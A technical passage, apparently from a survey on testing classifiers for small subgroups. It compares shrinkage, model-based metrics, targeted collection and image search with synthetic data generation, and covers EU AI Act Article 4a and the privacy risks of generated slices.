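$$\mu_a = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{gender}} + \theta_{\text{age}} + \theta_{\text{race}} + \theta_a + \beta\cdot x_a$$

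θₐ is the group's own departure from the sum of the other effects, and xₐ describes its members, for example by their average number of emergency visits. Suppose a model is 85% accurate in general, with effects of −1 point for women, −3 for people over 80 and −2 for Hispanic patients. If θₐ is zero, the model's estimated accuracy for the group of six is 79%.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}(\mu_a-Z_a)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

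where the second sum covers all the effects except θ₀. The penalty λ controls the borrowing. At zero, every group keeps its own slice score, and at a very high value all groups get the same estimate. In between, a group receives its own departure only if its data strongly support one, which six patients rarely can. If the classifier fails only on the combination of attributes, the method is therefore likely to miss it. The tester chooses λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the rest. Bi and colleagues warn that choosing such a setting for the best average result can conceal errors in a small subgroup.

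To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from them. Structured regression and two simpler kinds of shrinkage, including empirical Bayes, were much more accurate than the plain slice scores, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best on small groups.

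The intervals improved less than the estimates. Those from structured regression had about the right coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, the same reduction you would get from 56% more examples in the slice. The researchers also found no detectable difference in the false negative rate between groups. They attribute this to a lack of data and caution against reading it as evidence that the model works equally well for all groups.

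A tester can sometimes also use results from other organisations. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where several clients use the same model, such as hospitals that bought the same software. Each client shares the average result and size of every group, but no individual records. Adding even one other client's results made the estimates more accurate. For a group of six Hispanic women over 80, results for the same group at another hospital may well be more relevant than results for other groups at their own hospital.

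### Modelling the classifier's scores

Accuracy records only whether each output was right, but many classifiers also produce a score, such as the predicted probability of readmission. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use these scores to get more information from each patient. In a simple version of their method, the scores S of patients with group a, other attributes x and true label y follow a normal distribution:

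$$S \mid a,x,y \sim N(\mu_{a,x,y},\,\sigma^2_{a,x,y})$$

The model's means and variances share effects across groups, much as in structured regression. The tester fits the model to the whole test set, simulates many new scores for the real patients, and calculates the metric from them. If six women in the subgroup returned to hospital, their plain false negative rate can only be 0%, 17%, 33% and so on. If the fitted scores of patients like them average one standard deviation above the referral threshold, the model-based rate is 16%. The model-based rate takes account of how close the scores came to the threshold as well as which side they fell on.

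This method resembles synthetic data generation, but it simulates only the scores. The patients, their attributes and their labels are real, so the tester has no invented records or labels to check. The simulated scores still have to follow the right distribution, so Miller and colleagues compare how well the model and a smoothed histogram of the group's own scores predict held-out scores. If the histogram predicts them better, they advise revising the model or going back to the plain slice score.

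The method was tested on simulated heart-risk data, with five million simulated people as the ground truth, and on readmission data for diabetes patients. Its estimates were usually more accurate than the plain scores, especially for small groups. But when the effects of race and age depended on each other and the fitted model ignored this, its estimates of how well the classifier ranked patients were much worse than the plain scores. The check of the model's fit detected the problem in that experiment, but it can reveal little about a group with only six members.

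The intervals were slightly too narrow in these experiments. When Herlihy and colleagues applied the method to the diabetes data, its intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have, and its estimates were clearly less accurate than those from structured regression.

### Comparisons with generated data

Van Breugel and colleagues found that generated rows beat model-based metrics on small groups. Structured regression also beat model-based metrics, but on different data, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is better. Herlihy and colleagues cited 3S-Testing as related work but did not test it.

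A rough calculation suggests that shrinkage would be nearly as accurate as generated rows. Suppose the true accuracies of the race groups in the Adult data vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tester knew the average and this spread, shrinkage estimates would be off by about 3.5 points on average for a group with 21 rows. Estimates from generated rows were off by an average of 2.7 and 3.5 points for the two smallest groups. The real spread may be larger or smaller, and it is hard to estimate from five groups. Still, the shrinkage formula takes seconds to apply and needs no generator, so studies of generated slices should include it as a baseline.

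### Finding more real members

Miller and colleagues write that "there is no substitute for better data". Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many examples. The next table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a classifier that scores 80%.

| Real examples | Extra examples since the previous row | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | 58% to 92% | 34 points |
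| 80 | 60 | 70% to 87% | 17 points |
| 320 | 240 | 75% to 84% | 9 points |
| 1,280 | 960 | 78% to 82% | 4 points |

The first halving takes only 60 more people. Adding 44 would bring the slice to 64, the number at which real examples match a generator with a bias of 5 points. Enlarging the whole test set is a wasteful way to find them. If six in every 5,000 patients are Hispanic women over 80, a random sample would need about 67,000 patients to include 80 such women. If the hospital's records already show age, sex and ethnicity, the tester can select members of the subgroup directly. Choosing them at random from all members keeps the slice representative, which no generator can guarantee.

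Photographs rarely come with such records, but a tester can search for photographs by description. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool for this called AdaVision. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The user marks some of the classifier's outputs as right or wrong and rejects pictures that don't fit the description. The next search looks for pictures that match the description and resemble the failures found so far.

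Forty people tried AdaVision on image classifiers, object detectors and captioning models. They found almost twice as many failures with it as with a plain search. For example, Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. The test images were real photographs, so the failures could not have come from a faulty image generator.

AdaVision is good at finding failures because it searches for more of them, but this makes it unsuitable for estimating how common they are. To measure a failure rate, Gao and colleagues ran a new search with the description alone and labelled the first 50 matching pictures, leaving out any that users had already seen. A tester with a fixed subgroup can do the same. This sample still isn't random, since the pictures that best match a phrase may be unusually clear examples. The method also depends on what people have photographed and on how well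 CLIP matches pictures to the description. Gao and colleagues say that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images, and that the search gets worse as descriptions become more complex.

### What only generation can provide

None of these methods can produce new inputs. A search can find only existing photographs. Structured regression can estimate accuracy for a group with no members in the test set by adding up the effects of its attributes, but it can't supply a record that the classifier gets wrong.

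These alternatives also can't change one attribute and hold the rest fixed, as invariance and directional tests require. Two real patients who differ by one emergency admission almost always differ in other ways too, and regression can adjust only for the differences that were recorded. Generating synthetic data is therefore hardest to replace for these tests and easiest for estimating accuracy.

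### The EU rule on sensitive data

Borrowing and targeted collection both require knowing who belongs to the subgroup, which can mean using legally protected data. European law calls details such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health "special categories" of personal data. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only under strict conditions.

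The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the rule to a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The new article keeps the main condition that a provider may use sensitive data only if bias detection "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". The provider must also secure the data, restrict access to it, pass none of it on to others, delete it when the work is done, and record why other data would not have been enough.

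Unlike the old rule, Article 4a also allows deployers (the organisations that use high-risk systems) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems to process such data, under the same safeguards. The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. While the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked for the strict necessity test to stay, according to the National Law Review. Organisations can already rely on the article, although the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

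The condition gives a tester a legal reason to consider generated data first. Its scope is less clear, because Article 4a doesn't specify how accurate a synthetic test must be to count as effective, and that probably depends on the test's purpose. Sentences made from templates can show that a detector treats two groups differently without using anyone's personal data. But a tester usually needs data from real members of the group to estimate an error rate, at least to check the generator, and the evidence on the bias of generated slices could help justify using that data.

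Generating synthetic data doesn't necessarily avoid the rule either. A tester who trains CTGAN on patients' ethnicity and health records is processing sensitive data, and presumably needs a legal basis for that step.

### Privacy in a group of six

Generators can copy their training data, as Dar and colleagues found with medical images, so a generated slice can also reveal information about the people in that data. Small groups may be more exposed than large ones because they supply little data and CTGAN repeats their rows more often in training. But Dar and colleagues did not compare demographic groups in their experiments.

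Copies are also easier to trace to a real person in a small group. Suppose a tester generates 6,000 records of Hispanic women over 80 from six real patients, and 1% are near copies, an average of ten per patient. Someone who knows that a particular woman attended the hospital could recognise her from her age and a few diagnoses, then learn the rest of her record. Even without near copies, the data can reveal private information. If all six women were readmitted, the generator may label nearly every synthetic record in the group as readmitted, which reveals each real woman's outcome.

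The tester should therefore protect a generated slice as carefully as the original records until a check for copies shows this is unnecessary. Deleting near copies reduces the risk but can change the mix of the slice. With only six real members in the subgroup, the remaining generated records may be the ones that least resemble them.
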